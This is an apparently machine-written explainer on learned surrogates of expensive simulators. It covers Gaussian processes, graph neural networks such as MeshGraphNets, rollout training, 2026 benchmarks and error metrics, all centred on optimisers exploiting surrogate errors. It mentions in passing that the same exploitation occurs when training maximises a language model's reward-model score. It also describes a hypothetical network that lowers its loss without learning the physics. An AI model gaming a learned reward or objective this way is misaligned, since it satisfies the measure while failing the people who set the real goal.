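# Learned surrogate models of expensive simulators: graph neural networks and the exploitation of their errors

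## Simulators, surrogates and optimisers

A surrogate model approximates the output of a simulator that takes much more computation to run. Engineers run the simulator a limited number of times, train the surrogate on the results, and then query the surrogate instead. The practice grew out of industrial statistics and engineering, and people now use it to design aircraft, study epidemics and route shared taxis. Many recent surrogates are graph neural networks, which represent a shape or a material as a set of points joined by edges. Surrogates make it practical to run searches that would take too much computation on the simulator itself. But they also make errors, and a search for the best predicted design tends to find designs that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be good.

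Suppose an engineer wants to reduce the drag of an aircraft wing. A list of numbers, x, describes the wing's sweep angle, its span and the curve of its cross-section. The simulator is a program that computes how a system behaves from equations or rules. Here it uses the equations of airflow to compute the drag, f(x). *Computer Experiments* (Koehler and Owen, 1996) treats such programs as deterministic functions, meaning that simulating the same wing twice gives the same drag, without the noise of a wind tunnel. The surrogate, written f̂ and read "f-hat", takes the same x and predicts f(x). Drag is the objective, the quantity to minimise (or, in other problems, maximise). The optimiser is the procedure that searches the possible wings for the best value of the objective.

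Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeBench*, a benchmark of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, write the full problem like this:

minimise J(u, x) subject to R(u; x) = 0, gᵢ(u, x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(u, x) = 0.

J is the objective, u is the state of the flow around the wing, and the condition R = 0 requires that flow to obey the governing equations for a wing of shape x. The g and h terms are engineering constraints, such as a minimum thickness or a required lift. Without them, the optimiser could minimise drag by removing the wing. Most of the computation goes into satisfying R = 0, because the simulator has to solve for the flow for every new x before it can compute the drag. The surrogate skips this step and makes a prediction directly from the shape.

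Optimisers search in different ways. Adjoint methods compute the slope of the objective in every design variable at once, and the computation required barely grows with the number of variables, but they need a differentiable simulator. Evolutionary methods treat f as a black box and create new designs from the better existing ones. In the newest methods, a language model proposes designs, receives the results and proposes again. All of these methods use the returned values to guide the search, so an optimiser given f̂ in place of f will minimise f̂.

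### What a surrogate saves

Fazliani and colleagues timed simulators and surrogates for the same designs. One simulator run for a delta wing, a wing with a triangular outline, takes about 450 CPU-hours. VortexNet, a graph neural network that corrects a fast approximate airflow calculation, takes about 0.1 GPU-seconds. The hardware differs, so the ratio of the two figures means little. A search with 3,000 evaluations, the budget in one of ShapeBench's sample runs, would take 1.35 million CPU-hours in the simulator. That is more than fourteen months of continuous running on one 128-core machine, compared with about five GPU-minutes for the surrogate.

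That comparison leaves out the compute needed to generate the training data. VortexNet's training data covered 15 delta wings (three sweep angles, each with five cross-sections) at 40 flight conditions each, for a total of 600 simulator runs. At 450 CPU-hours each, these runs would take 270,000 CPU-hours. The surrogate therefore saves compute only if its users make well over 600 queries, which an optimiser does quickly.

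For an airfoil, the two-dimensional cross-section of a wing, the gap is much smaller. A run of the simulator XFOIL takes about 508 milliseconds of CPU time, and NeuralFoil, a machine-learning surrogate with some physics built in, takes about 1.2. Both figures are for a CPU, so here they can be compared directly, and NeuralFoil is roughly 420 times faster. But 3,000 runs of XFOIL still take under half an hour, so speed can't be the only attraction. NeuralFoil always returns an answer, whereas a solver may fail to converge. Its predictions also change smoothly with the shape, which suits optimisers that use gradients, and each prediction comes with a confidence score.

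### From polynomials to Gaussian processes

Engineers faced the same limits on computing time long before they had neural networks. The textbook chapter *Chapter 2 Four Motivating Datasets* reports that in the late 1990s a single airflow simulation for a rocket booster took between five and 20 hours. Even a fast simulator can take too long when there are many inputs. An earlier chapter of the same book, *Chapter 1 Historical Perspective*, uses the example of a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing with nine inputs. Nine inputs make 36 pairs, so a grid of 10,000 points for each pair would require 360,000 runs. At one second per run, that would take 100 hours and still not show how three inputs act together.

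The oldest surrogates were polynomials. In response surface methodology, which statisticians developed for improving industrial processes, an experimenter measures the output at a few planned settings and fits a simple surface through the results. With two inputs, the quadratic version is

f̂(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₁x₁² + β₂₂x₂² + β₁₂x₁x₂.

The experimenter usually starts by fitting a flat surface, follows it uphill, takes new measurements there and fits again. Near the top, where curvature matters, the experimenter fits a quadratic surface instead. A confirmation test then checks the predicted optimum. The surface has to be accurate only near the current data, and a person reviews every step. Computer simulation weakened both protections, because its users wanted surfaces that covered the whole range of designs and searches that ran automatically.

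Quadratic surrogates fit poorly across the whole input range. In *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, Jones (2001) fits a quadratic to a curve with two valleys, and the quadratic's lowest point is not close to the bottom of either valley. Running the simulator at that point and refitting barely changes the quadratic, so the search stalls there. Jones recommends surfaces that pass exactly through every simulator result and can change shape as results accumulate.

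The surrogate that became standard does this and also estimates its own error. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) modelled the simulator's output as if a random process had produced it. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which geologists had used since the 1960s under the name kriging. Statisticians often call the fitted surrogate an emulator.

The randomness in the model represents the engineer's uncertainty about the simulator's output, since the simulator itself is deterministic. Before any run, the drag of a given wing could lie anywhere in a broad range around some typical value. Wings of nearly the same shape should have nearly the same drag, so the model makes the unknown values at two designs strongly correlated when the designs are close together and almost uncorrelated when they are far apart. Running the simulator on one design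 gives its drag exactly, narrows the range for similar designs, and leaves the range for distant ones about as wide as before.

Koehler and Owen give a small example with one input, and it is worth working through. Read the input as the sweep angle, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the output as drag in arbitrary units. The simulator has returned a drag of 0.7 at x = 0.3, 0.3 at x = 0.5, and 0.5 at x = 0.8. The correlation between two designs a distance d apart is exp(−20d²), and the variance of the process is 0.05. The best estimate of the typical value comes out at 0.524, and the prediction is that value plus one bump for each run:

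f̂(x) = 0.524 + 0.350·exp(−20(x − 0.3)²) − 0.387·exp(−20(x − 0.5)²) + 0.038·exp(−20(x − 0.8)²).

The three weights are the ones that make the curve pass through all three results. Let r be the list of correlations between a new design and the three runs, and R the table of correlations among the runs. The variance of the prediction is 0.05 × (1 − rᵀR⁻¹r), plus a correction because the typical value is also an estimate. The variance is exactly zero at a design the simulator has already run. Far from every run, r shrinks towards zero and the first term rises towards 0.05, the variance before any runs.

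| Scaled sweep angle | Predicted drag | Plus or minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (already run) | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The curve reaches its lowest point at about 0.56, where the predicted drag is lower than for any wing simulated so far. An optimiser that uses only the prediction would choose that wing. It may be a good choice, but the true drag could easily be 0.35, which is higher than the drag of the wing already simulated at 0.5. Bayesian optimisation, a family of search methods, uses both the prediction and its uncertainty to decide where to run the simulator next.

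The error bars are only as reliable as the assumed correlation. When Koehler and Owen replace the 20 in the example with 2, so that drag changes more slowly with sweep, the bars between the runs become much narrower, though the three results are the same. In practice the modeller estimates such numbers from the data, and those estimates can be wrong. Jones shows a case in which the first few points make a function look smooth and nearly quadratic. The standard errors are then far too small, and the search misses the true minimum even when it allows for five of them.

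Gaussian processes also become slow to fit as data accumulate, because fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs. Koehler and Owen imagine an hour of simulation followed by a minute of fitting. With 24 times as many runs, the simulation takes a day and the fitting takes more than nine and a half days. NeuralFoil's training set holds tens of millions of XFOIL runs, far more than a plain Gaussian process could handle. Engineers also often need the pressure over the whole wing rather than a single drag figure, for instance to work out how the wing bends under load. *Multifidelity Graph Neural Networks for 3D Flow Prediction in Aircraft Design Optimization* (2026) calls graph neural networks a natural choice for this work because they can operate directly on the irregular meshes that describe aircraft shapes.

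A surrogate can match its simulator perfectly and still be wrong about a real wing, because the simulator is itself an approximation. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) addresses the gap between simulator and reality. Its method fits a simulator's unknown settings to physical observations, then tries to correct for any mismatch that remains at the best settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan applied it to data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk. Surrogate exploitation concerns the gap between the surrogate f̂ and the simulator f, and for that purpose the simulator's output counts as correct.

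### Prediction, ranking and search

Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on how it is used. The least demanding use is predicting typical cases. For example, manufactured wings differ slightly from their design, and an engineer may want the average drag over these variations. In such an average, f̂'s overestimates for some wings partly cancel its underestimates for others. A surrogate with a low average error on wings like those in its training data is good enough for this purpose.

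When a surrogate is used to rank a fixed list, the order near the top matters most. Suppose an engineer has 500 candidate wings, sorts them by predicted drag and sends the best five to the simulator. A surrogate that put every wing's drag 10 per cent too high would predict badly but rank the wings perfectly. Even a small average error, however, can put the wrong wing first if the leading candidates differ by less than that error.

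In an open search, the optimiser generates its own candidates instead of choosing from a list, so f̂ has to be right, or at least not too optimistic, wherever the optimiser can reach. Koehler and Owen, who saw the appeal early, suggest that once f̂ is fast enough for millions of evaluations, one could simply take the best of a million random inputs. In the same passage they note that the approximation may hold adequately in a region of interest, "though not necessarily over the whole domain". This caveat is a problem for their suggestion, because a million draws from the whole domain will include many from regions where nobody has checked f̂. An optimiser makes this problem worse than random draws do, since it moves towards inputs with better predictions.

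Surrogate exploitation occurs when an optimiser selects inputs that score well because the surrogate is wrong about them. Fazliani and colleagues use the term slightly more narrowly, for optimisation that pushes designs outside the region where the surrogate is valid. The broader definition also covers errors that make ordinary designs score too well, since these errors can determine how designs rank.

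A surrogate's errors can be exploited only if its output influences which inputs are chosen. When an engineer predicts typical cases, the surrogate plays no part in choosing the wings. The predictions may still be poor, especially for out-of-distribution wings, meaning those unlike the training data, but a wing does not appear more often because f̂ underestimates its drag. In a ranking by predicted drag, that error moves the wing up the list. A fixed list limits the damage because it contains a set number of candidates, each of which someone thought worth including. An open search has neither limit. These limits are also absent when training pushes up the scores from a reward model, which learns from human preference judgements to score a language model's outputs.

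Fazliani and colleagues report that when an optimiser maximises NeuralFoil's predicted lift-to-drag ratio without constraints, it moves towards thin, strongly curved airfoils and reaches predicted ratios of 400 to 700. They call these shapes aerodynamically meaningless. NeuralFoil's confidence score falls towards zero during the search, but an optimiser that uses only the predicted ratio does not respond to that score.

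## How a graph neural network learns to imitate a simulator

A polynomial or a Gaussian process takes a fixed list of numbers, such as the sweep and span of a wing. A simulator divides the wing and the air around it into a mesh of thousands of points joined by edges, and computes the flow at every point. A mesh doesn't fit into a fixed list, because the number of points can differ from wing to wing and the points have no natural order. A graph neural network can take the mesh directly. It applies the same small calculations at every point and along every edge, so it can run on a mesh of any size.

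Many of the graph neural networks that engineers now use as surrogates descend from two systems that DeepMind researchers published in 2020. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin et al., 2020) introduced Graph Network-based Simulators (GNS), which imitate simulators that represent a material as moving particles. *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato et al., 2020) introduced MeshGraphNets, which adapt the method to meshes. Both systems predict one short time step at a time. They turn the current state into a graph, pass information along its edges, predict how each node will change, apply the change and repeat from the new state.

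### Turning a state into a graph

GNS makes each particle a node and draws an edge between any two particles within a fixed distance of each other. In most of the two-dimensional tests, that distance was 0.015 in a container about 1 unit wide, which gave each particle about 10 to 20 neighbours. The particles move, so the program redraws the edges at every step. Each node holds the particle's five most recent velocities, its material and its distance from any nearby wall. Each edge holds the displacement between its two particles and the length of that displacement.

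The network receives only the particles' positions relative to one another, so the nodes do not hold absolute positions. Water splashes the same way at both ends of a tank, and with relative positions the network makes the same prediction at both without having to learn the physics twice. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found this version clearly more accurate than one with absolute positions. In MeshGraphNets, switching to absolute positions raised the rollout error for airflow around an airfoil from 11.5 to 26.5.

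MeshGraphNets takes its nodes and edges from the simulator's own mesh. Each node holds the physical quantities at that point, such as the momentum and density of the air, and a label that marks it as fluid, wall or inflow. Mesh edges alone are not enough for cloth, because when a flag folds, points that are far apart along the mesh can touch. MeshGraphNets therefore adds "world edges" between points that are close in space. Pfaff and colleagues found that without these edges, rollout errors rose by 51 per cent for a flag and by 92 per cent for cloth meeting a sphere. The sphere and the cloth have separate meshes, so without world edges the network could not compute their contact.

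Two small neural networks, called encoders, then convert the features of each node and each edge into a vector (list) of 128 numbers. All later calculations use these vectors.

### Message passing

One round of message passing updates every edge and then every node:

e′ᵢⱼ = g(eᵢⱼ, vᵢ, vⱼ)

v′ᵢ = h(vᵢ, Σⱼ e′ᵢⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the vector at node i, vⱼ is the vector at a neighbouring node j, and eᵢⱼ is the vector on the edge between them. The function g is a small neural network that combines these three into a new edge vector, e′ᵢⱼ, which acts as the message from j to i. Σⱼ sums the messages from all of node i's neighbours. A second small network, h, combines that sum with the old vector at node i to give the new one, v′ᵢ. In practice, each round adds the networks' outputs to the old edge and node vectors instead of replacing them.

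Within a round, every edge uses the same g and every node uses the same h. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms and can have any number of them, so nodes with three neighbours and nodes with eight can share one h. Each round usually has its own g and h, which gave better rollouts in the GNS tests.

These networks have no laws of physics programmed in, but their input features make some laws easy to learn. In the cloth model, each mesh edge stores the distance between two points along the unstretched fabric and their current distance in space. From these distances, g can compute how far the fabric has stretched, and the sum in h can combine the pulls from all sides. When Pfaff and colleagues ran GNS on cloth without the unstretched distances, its errors built up until the simulation became unstable.

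A chain of five nodes can illustrate how far information travels if simple arithmetic replaces the neural networks. Each message is the neighbour's current value, and each node adds the messages it receives to its own value. Node 1 starts at 1 and the others start at 0.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
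| After round 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 4 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Node 5 is four edges from node 1 and stays at zero until the fourth round. A better g or h would not speed this up, because node 5 receives messages only from node 4, and after two rounds node 4 has received no information from node 1. In general, information travels at most k edges in k rounds.

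GNS used 10 rounds of message passing and MeshGraphNets used 15. More rounds usually improved accuracy, but the computation grows in proportion. The limited reach of these rounds often does little harm over a short time step, since a disturbance doesn't move far and can travel further in the next step. It does more harm when a surrogate has to predict the final, steady flow around a wing in a single pass, because the whole shape of the wing affects the pressure at every point.

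### From one step to a rollout

After the last round, another small network, the decoder, turns each node's vector into a predicted change, p. For airflow, p is the change in momentum and density, and the program adds it to the current values q:

q(t+1) = q(t) + p.

For particles and cloth, p is an acceleration, so the update also needs the previous position:

q(t+1) = p + 2q(t) − q(t−1).

Suppose a point on a flag has moved from 1.4 to 2.0 in one step, so its velocity is 0.6 per step. If the network predicts an acceleration of 0.4, the velocity rises to 1.0 and the point moves to 3.0. The new positions form the next graph. A rollout repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times, without using the simulator after the starting state.

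### Training on pairs of states

The training data are saved simulator runs, split into pairs of successive states. In GNS, a run of 1,000 steps gives 995 pairs, because each input includes five past velocities. For each pair, the network predicts the particles' accelerations from the earlier state. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and simulated accelerations, averaged over the particles. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the encoders, every g and h, and the decoder together to reduce the loss. Training took from a few hours to a week in the GNS tests.

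During training, the program rescales each input and each target to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Otherwise a quantity with large values, such as momentum, could dominate one with small values, such as density. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found in early experiments that this normalisation sped up training but did not noticeably improve the final accuracy.

A network trained on single steps accumulates errors during a rollout. Its training inputs all come directly from the simulator, but from the second step of a rollout onwards, its inputs contain its own errors. These inputs are slightly out-of-distribution, so the network makes larger errors on them, which makes the next inputs even worse.

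Both 2020 systems deal with this by adding random noise to the training inputs. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a point that is at 2 and will be at 3 one step later, so the correct change is 1. Training shifts the input to 2.1 and lowers the target change to 0.9, so that the next position is still 3. After many such examples, the network tends to push a slightly wrong state back towards the right one. GNS adds noise to all five past velocities and lets it accumulate from one to the next, to mimic how error builds up in a real rollout.

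In the GNS tests, a moderate amount of noise gave the most accurate rollouts, but single-step accuracy fell as the noise increased. A modeller who tuned the system only on single-step accuracy would therefore remove the noise that makes long rollouts more accurate.

When the network predicts accelerations, no training target can correct the noise in both position and velocity. Suppose the point on the flag is again at 1.4, then 2.0, then 3.0, and noise moves the middle position to 2.1. The point's apparent velocity is now 0.7. An acceleration of 0.2 brings it to the correct position, 3.0, but with a velocity of 0.9 instead of 1.0. An acceleration of 0.3 gives the correct velocity but puts the point at 3.1. Pfaff and colleagues used a weighted average of these two accelerations as the target and got the best results with 90 per cent of the weight on the one that corrects velocity.

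Another approach is to train on rollouts, feeding the network's predictions back in as inputs and penalising the error over many steps. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on car crashes. It takes more computation, and Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues also raise a subtler objection, using the example of a pendulum that always starts from rest. A network that has not quite learned the physics could store the starting position in the last decimal places of its predictions, then set the velocity to zero whenever the pendulum returns there. It would score well over whole runs but do worse on a pendulum that starts with a push. This is a thought experiment, but it shows how training can lower the loss without the network learning the physics.

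Training with noise prepares a network for small errors around the states in the simulator runs, but not for shapes or materials absent from those runs.

### What the 2020 systems achieved

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues tested GNS on water, sand and "goop", a sticky material that deforms permanently. Most of the datasets had 1,000 training runs, and the largest had about 20,000 particles. In the three-dimensional water test, the typical error in a particle's coordinate was about 0.0001 of the container's width after one step and about 0.1 over an 800-step rollout. For sand, the error was about 0.02 over a 350-step rollout. Water is chaotic, so even a very good model's predicted positions for individual particles would drift away from the simulator's. The rollouts still looked realistic, including one with 28,000 particles from a model whose training runs had about 2,500. But in a container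 shaken for 1,500 steps, a solid block gradually lost its shape, and one version of the goop model left a blob stuck to a wall when it should have fallen.

GNS did not save much computing time. On a GPU, it took between 51 and 345 per cent of the original simulators' time on a six-core CPU, and it was slower in 10 of 16 comparisons. It spent most of its time finding each particle's neighbours. The aim was to show that a network could learn such varied physics at all.

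MeshGraphNets was much faster than the simulators it was trained to imitate. Pfaff and colleagues trained it on 1,000 runs for each of six datasets, then timed it on a GPU and on the same eight-core CPU that ran the simulators.

| Simulated system | Steps per run | Speed-up on the same CPU | Speed-up on a GPU | Full-rollout error as a multiple of one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, fixed mesh | 400 | 22 | 215 | 129 |
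| Flag, changing mesh | 250 | 16 | 31 | 96 |
| Cloth and moving sphere | 500 | 4 | 12 | 97 |
| Bending plate | 400 | 17 | 89 | 60 |
| Water around a cylinder | 600 | 5 | 35 | 17 |
| Air around an airfoil | 600 | 22 | 289 | 37 |

The CPU column is the fairer comparison, because the simulators in these tests could not use a GPU. Pfaff and colleagues attribute much of the speedup to the surrogate's longer time steps. The airflow simulator computes 100 internal steps for each surrogate step, and the cloth simulator computes 16.

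The last column shows how errors build up. One model trained on 400-step simulations remained stable for 40,000 steps, but a stable rollout can still be wrong. The flag rollouts drifted away from the simulator's after about 50 steps, because small differences grow quickly in folding cloth.

Pfaff and colleagues also ran the airfoil model outside its training distribution. At angles of up to 35 degrees, compared with up to 25 in training, the rollout error rose from 11.5 to 12.4. At air speeds of Mach 0.7 to 0.9, above the training range of 0.2 to 0.7, it rose to 13.1. These increases are small, but the researchers chose the new conditions in advance, whereas an optimiser would search for conditions where the model predicts unusually good results.

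### Predicting the motion or only the outcome

A model that predicts the next state can be used for objectives that nobody had in mind during training. In an early example, *Graph Networks as Learnable Physics Engines for Inference and Control* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Heess and colleagues, 2018) represented simulated robots as graphs, with body parts as nodes and joints as edges, and trained a graph network on the results of random movements. A planner then used the network to predict the motion produced by a sequence of actions, computed a chosen reward for that motion, and followed the reward's gradient to improve the actions. Because the network was trained without the reward, a planner with a different reward could have used the same network. Similarly, an engineer could use one step-by-step surrogate of a crash to minimise first how far a door pillar moves inwards and later the deceleration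 of the cabin.

Other surrogates predict only the outcome. Wong, Lestandi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Based Surrogate Model of Physics Simulations for Geometry Design*, encode an airfoil and pass messages in the usual way, then average the vectors of all n nodes and decode the average into one number:

y = δ((1/n) Σᵢ v′ᵢ).

Here y is the drag coefficient and δ is a small neural network. The training data were 6,372 airflow simulations of 1,448 airfoils. The error for drag was 14.2 per cent on 90 simulations of 30 other airfoils. Each model predicts only the quantity it was trained on, so lift required a separate model, which had an error of 8.4 per cent.

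The graph in this study is much like the five-node chain. It contains only points on the airfoil's surface, each with edges only to its left and right neighbours. The test airfoils had more than 500 points, and the network ran five rounds of message passing, so each node received information from only five points on either side, in addition to its own position and the speed of the oncoming air. The network combines information from the nose and the tail only in the average. That may be acceptable for lift and drag, which are totals over the surface, but the pressure at each point depends on the whole shape.

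A third option is to predict the whole final field in one pass. Pfaff and colleagues trained a version of MeshGraphNets to do this for the steady flow around an airfoil, and Wong and colleagues did it for the pressure on an airfoil and the stress in 3D-printed parts. These models have no rollout in which errors can build up, and an engineer can compute many different objectives from the predicted field. However, they don't predict the intermediate states that lead to it.

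| What the surrogate predicts | Training data from one simulator run | Objectives available without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The next state | Hundreds of pairs of successive states | Any that depend on the motion |
| The final field | One field, with a value at every node | Any that depend on the final state |
| A single outcome | One number | Only that outcome |

Step-by-step models seem to get far more data out of each run, but pairs from the same run are very similar. The 995 pairs from one GNS run all show the same body of water, while 995 separate runs would each show a different one. This matters when each run takes a long time to compute. Nabian and colleagues had 150 crash simulations of a car body, and they note that simulating a full-vehicle crash can take more than 15 hours on 16 CPUs. They tested step-by-step prediction and also a model that takes the time as an input and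 directly predicts the deformation at that moment, which avoids feeding errors back in.

### Choosing the simulator runs

The choice of simulator runs determines the training distribution. One approach is to spread the runs as evenly as possible over the range of possible designs. *Mask-Morph Graph U-Net* (Li, Lehrer and colleagues, 2026) does this with Latin hypercube sampling to build crash surrogates for car parts. For 1,000 runs, the method divides the range of each design parameter into 1,000 equal slices and uses every slice exactly once. This covers each parameter well on its own, but it covers combinations of parameters only sparsely. One of the parts, a U-shaped metal channel, has 16 parameters. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, there would be 65,536 combinations, far more than the 1,000 training runs.

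Another approach is to vary an existing design, as Li and colleagues did with the B-pillar, the post between a car's front and rear doors. They moved the top of the pillar by up to 5 per cent of its width in either direction and by up to 10 per cent along a second axis. They also pushed the pillar in or out by up to 10 per cent at one of three points. They again spread the samples evenly within those ranges, with 300 training runs for each version of the pillar. A surrogate built this way suits an engineer who wants to refine a design that already works, but an optimiser that can bend the pillar by 20 per cent will soon leave the training distribution.

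Step-by-step models also need training data with a variety of states. For GNS, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues randomised the starting position, speed and volume of the water. For the robots, the 2018 team applied random controls, which produce different movements from those of a robot pursuing a goal. Their model of a swimming robot had a higher error on movements from a trained controller than on the random movements it had trained on, though the increase was smaller than for an ordinary neural network.

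Some training sets reuse existing designs. The airfoils in the study by Wong and colleagues came from a public database, and most were presumably designed to fly well. Such a training set contains few very bad airfoils, but an optimiser may well generate some. Engineers can also add simulator runs during a search, but every search starts from an initial set chosen in one of these ways.

### Two models from 2026

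*Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation* (Kunz and Choudhary, 2026) applies the MeshGraphNets design to steel plates with holes. The model predicts the von Mises stress, a measure that engineers compare with the strength of the metal, at every point of the mesh in one pass. The training set combined 11 plates with 20 loads each, for 220 simulations, but it contained only 11 stress patterns. The simulations treat steel as linearly elastic, so doubling the load doubles the stress everywhere, and the 20 runs for each plate show the same pattern at different scales.

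Kunz and Choudhary then tested the model on new hole shapes. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average stress everywhere.

| New hole shape | R² |
|---|---|
| Hexagon | 0.97 |
| Triangle | 0.71 |
| Figure of eight | 0.32 |
| Large J | below 0 |

The training plates had circular, elliptical and square holes, so a hexagon was a small change. A random forest, which used the coordinates of each point instead of a graph, reached only 0.62 on it. The graph network is clearly better at generalizing to a similar shape, but it fails completely on a very different one. It also had trouble with the plate with no hole, which was in the training set. R² for that plate was about 0.90 at a load of 5,000 psi but just below zero at 800 psi, although only the scale of the stress had changed. R² is a harsh measure for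 this plate because the stress is almost uniform, which leaves little variation to explain.

Kunz and Choudhary overstate two properties of this model. Its 20 rounds of message passing carry information roughly 500 millimetres, because the mesh edges are about 25 millimetres long. That is twice the plate's width but only a third of its length, so the information does not cross the entire plate, as they say it does. The reach would be shorter on a finer mesh, and the model does not work at other mesh sizes. They also describe the model as unaffected by rotation, but turning the plate changes the horizontal and vertical displacements that the edges store separately. The inputs stay the same only when the plate is moved without being turned.

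Mask-Morph Graph U-Net, a crash model by Li and colleagues, adds coarser copies of the mesh so that information can travel farther in each round of message passing. It predicts a part's final deformation in one pass, without a rollout. The network runs two rounds on the full mesh, which has 3,000 to 8,000 nodes, then passes the information to smaller and smaller graphs. It runs 15 more rounds at the coarse level, where a single edge spans many edges of the original mesh, and passes the results back to the full mesh.

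Most of the coarse layers have separate weights for every edge, unlike the shared g and h of ordinary message passing. This lets them fit the crash behaviour more closely, but every design must use a coarse graph with the same connections. If a new part has a very different shape from the template, some of its points attach to the wrong region of the coarse graph. The "morph" step prevents this by first stretching the template to fit the new part. The "mask" step hides a random 20 per cent of the nodes during the first half of training, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training examples.

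Li and colleagues compared the full model with MeshGraphNets, a multiscale version of MeshGraphNets, and their own model with some parts removed. The figures are the average error, in millimetres, in the position of a point after the crash.

| Model | B-pillar | U-channel |
|---|---|---|
| MeshGraphNets | 0.211 | 2.70 |
| Multiscale MeshGraphNets | 0.139 | 2.30 |
| Li and colleagues, no morphing or masking | 0.213 | 1.80 |
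| Li and colleagues, morphing only | 0.140 | 1.54 |
| Li and colleagues, morphing and masking | 0.126 | 1.52 |

On the B-pillar, multiscale MeshGraphNets achieves most of the same improvement without morphing or masking. The new design makes more difference on the U-channel, where the shapes vary more. Labelling each node with its distances from the impact and from the fixed ends of the pillar, as well as its type, reduced the error from 0.188 to 0.126 millimetres. Otherwise, the network would have to compute these distances through message passing.

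The model still needs examples of each new part. When Li and colleagues trained it on other pillars and tested it on one it had not seen, the errors were much larger, especially when the new pillar differed in shape or scale. A little extra training on the new pillar helped a lot. On one pillar, a model trained on related pillars and then on 50 runs of the new one had an error of 0.28 millimetres, compared with 0.31 for a model trained from scratch on 300 runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second model, which made only half as many passes through its data. Prior training on pillars reduced the error on the U-channel by only 8 per cent.

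### Competition from transformers and neural operators

*PhysicsBench* (2026), a comparison of models for engineering design, lists neural operators as one of the two main alternatives to graph networks for irregular shapes. Neural operators learn to turn one function into another, such as the inflow along a boundary into the pressure throughout a pipe, and are designed to work at any resolution. Some represent a field as a combination of waves, which is easiest on a regular grid. *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (2025) tests such spectral models only on regular grids.

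Transformers use attention, which lets every point gather information from every other point in a single layer, so information is no longer limited to travelling one edge per round. However, the computation grows with the square of the number of points. Transolver, a transformer that often appears in these comparisons, avoids most of that computation. It learns to sort the points into a small number of groups, summarises each group in one vector, applies attention to those vectors and sends the results back to the points.

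Long-range communication takes a lot of computation on industrial meshes. *CarBench* (2025) compares graph networks, neural operators, transformers and other designs on car aerodynamics under one set of rules. Its dataset contains 8,150 cars with about 500,000 surface points each, according to *Adaptive Physics Transformer with Fused Global-Local Attention for Subsurface Energy Systems* (2026), which tests a new transformer on the same data. Fifteen rounds of message passing carry information across only a tiny part of such a surface. In their crash tests, Nabian and colleagues compared a version of MeshGraphNets with Transolver. Both predicted the overall deformation reasonably well, but neither matched the simulator's accuracy.

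The most informative comparison is in *Read, Write, Relax* (Kumar, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which compares three models of equal size trained on steady airflow through a branched pipe, with a mesh of about 60,000 cells. One was MeshGraphNets, one used attention through a small set of summary vectors, and one alternated between the two methods. The paper separates the errors by spatial scale. MeshGraphNets improved quickly at first, mostly in medium and fine detail, but then stopped improving at every scale. The attention model kept getting better at the broad pattern of the flow, but its errors in the finer detail stayed several times larger. Increasing the number of summary vectors from 8 to 512 made almost no difference.

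Kumar and colleagues designed the hybrid themselves, and it had lower errors at all scales and was the most accurate model in nearly every comparison they made. The MeshGraphNets in the pipe test had no coarse levels like those in the crash model, so the result doesn't rule out graph networks that have them. It does show that models of the same size can make different kinds of errors. An engineer who wants to reduce friction on the walls of a pipe needs accurate predictions of the steep changes in velocity next to the wall, which is the kind of detail that the attention model blurs.

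## How the accuracy of a surrogate is measured

Engineers usually test a surrogate on simulator runs that were not in its training data. They compute the error at every point of every test design, then reduce these errors to a few summary numbers. The choice of summary numbers and the choice of test designs can each change which surrogate looks best.

*Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch and colleagues, 2026) compares six surrogates on simulations of a racing-car front wing, which runs close to the ground and pushes the car down. The most accurate was AB-UPT, a transformer, with average errors of 0.85 per cent for lift and 0.89 per cent for drag. X-MeshGraphNet, which was developed from MeshGraphNets and was the only graph neural network in the comparison, was the least accurate, with errors of 8.87 per cent for lift and 13.80 per cent for drag. These are errors in the total force, but all six models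 predict the pressure and friction at each point of the surface, and most measures of accuracy start from those pointwise predictions.

### Errors across a field

The simplest measure is the mean squared error. If qᵢ is the simulator's value at point i and q̂ᵢ is the surrogate's prediction, then

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (q̂ᵢ − qᵢ)².

It comes in squared units, so an MSE of 0.1 for friction can't be compared with an MSE of 0.002 for pressure. Relative errors avoid this problem by dividing by the size of the true field:

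relative L₁ error = Σᵢ |q̂ᵢ − qᵢ| / Σᵢ |qᵢ|

relative L₂ error = √(Σᵢ (q̂ᵢ − qᵢ)²) / √(Σᵢ qᵢ²).

Suppose the true pressure is 1 at each of 100 points. If every prediction is off by 0.02, the L₁ and L₂ errors are both 2 per cent. If ten predictions are off by 0.2 and the rest are exact, the L₁ error is still 2 per cent but the L₂ error is 6.3 per cent. An L₂ error well above the L₁ error therefore suggests that the surrogate has its largest errors in a few places. In the racing-wing tests the L₂ error was higher for every model, by 10 to 32 per cent for pressure and by 26 to 62 per cent for friction. Cenzato and colleagues point to places such as the suction peak and the joints between the wing and its endplates.

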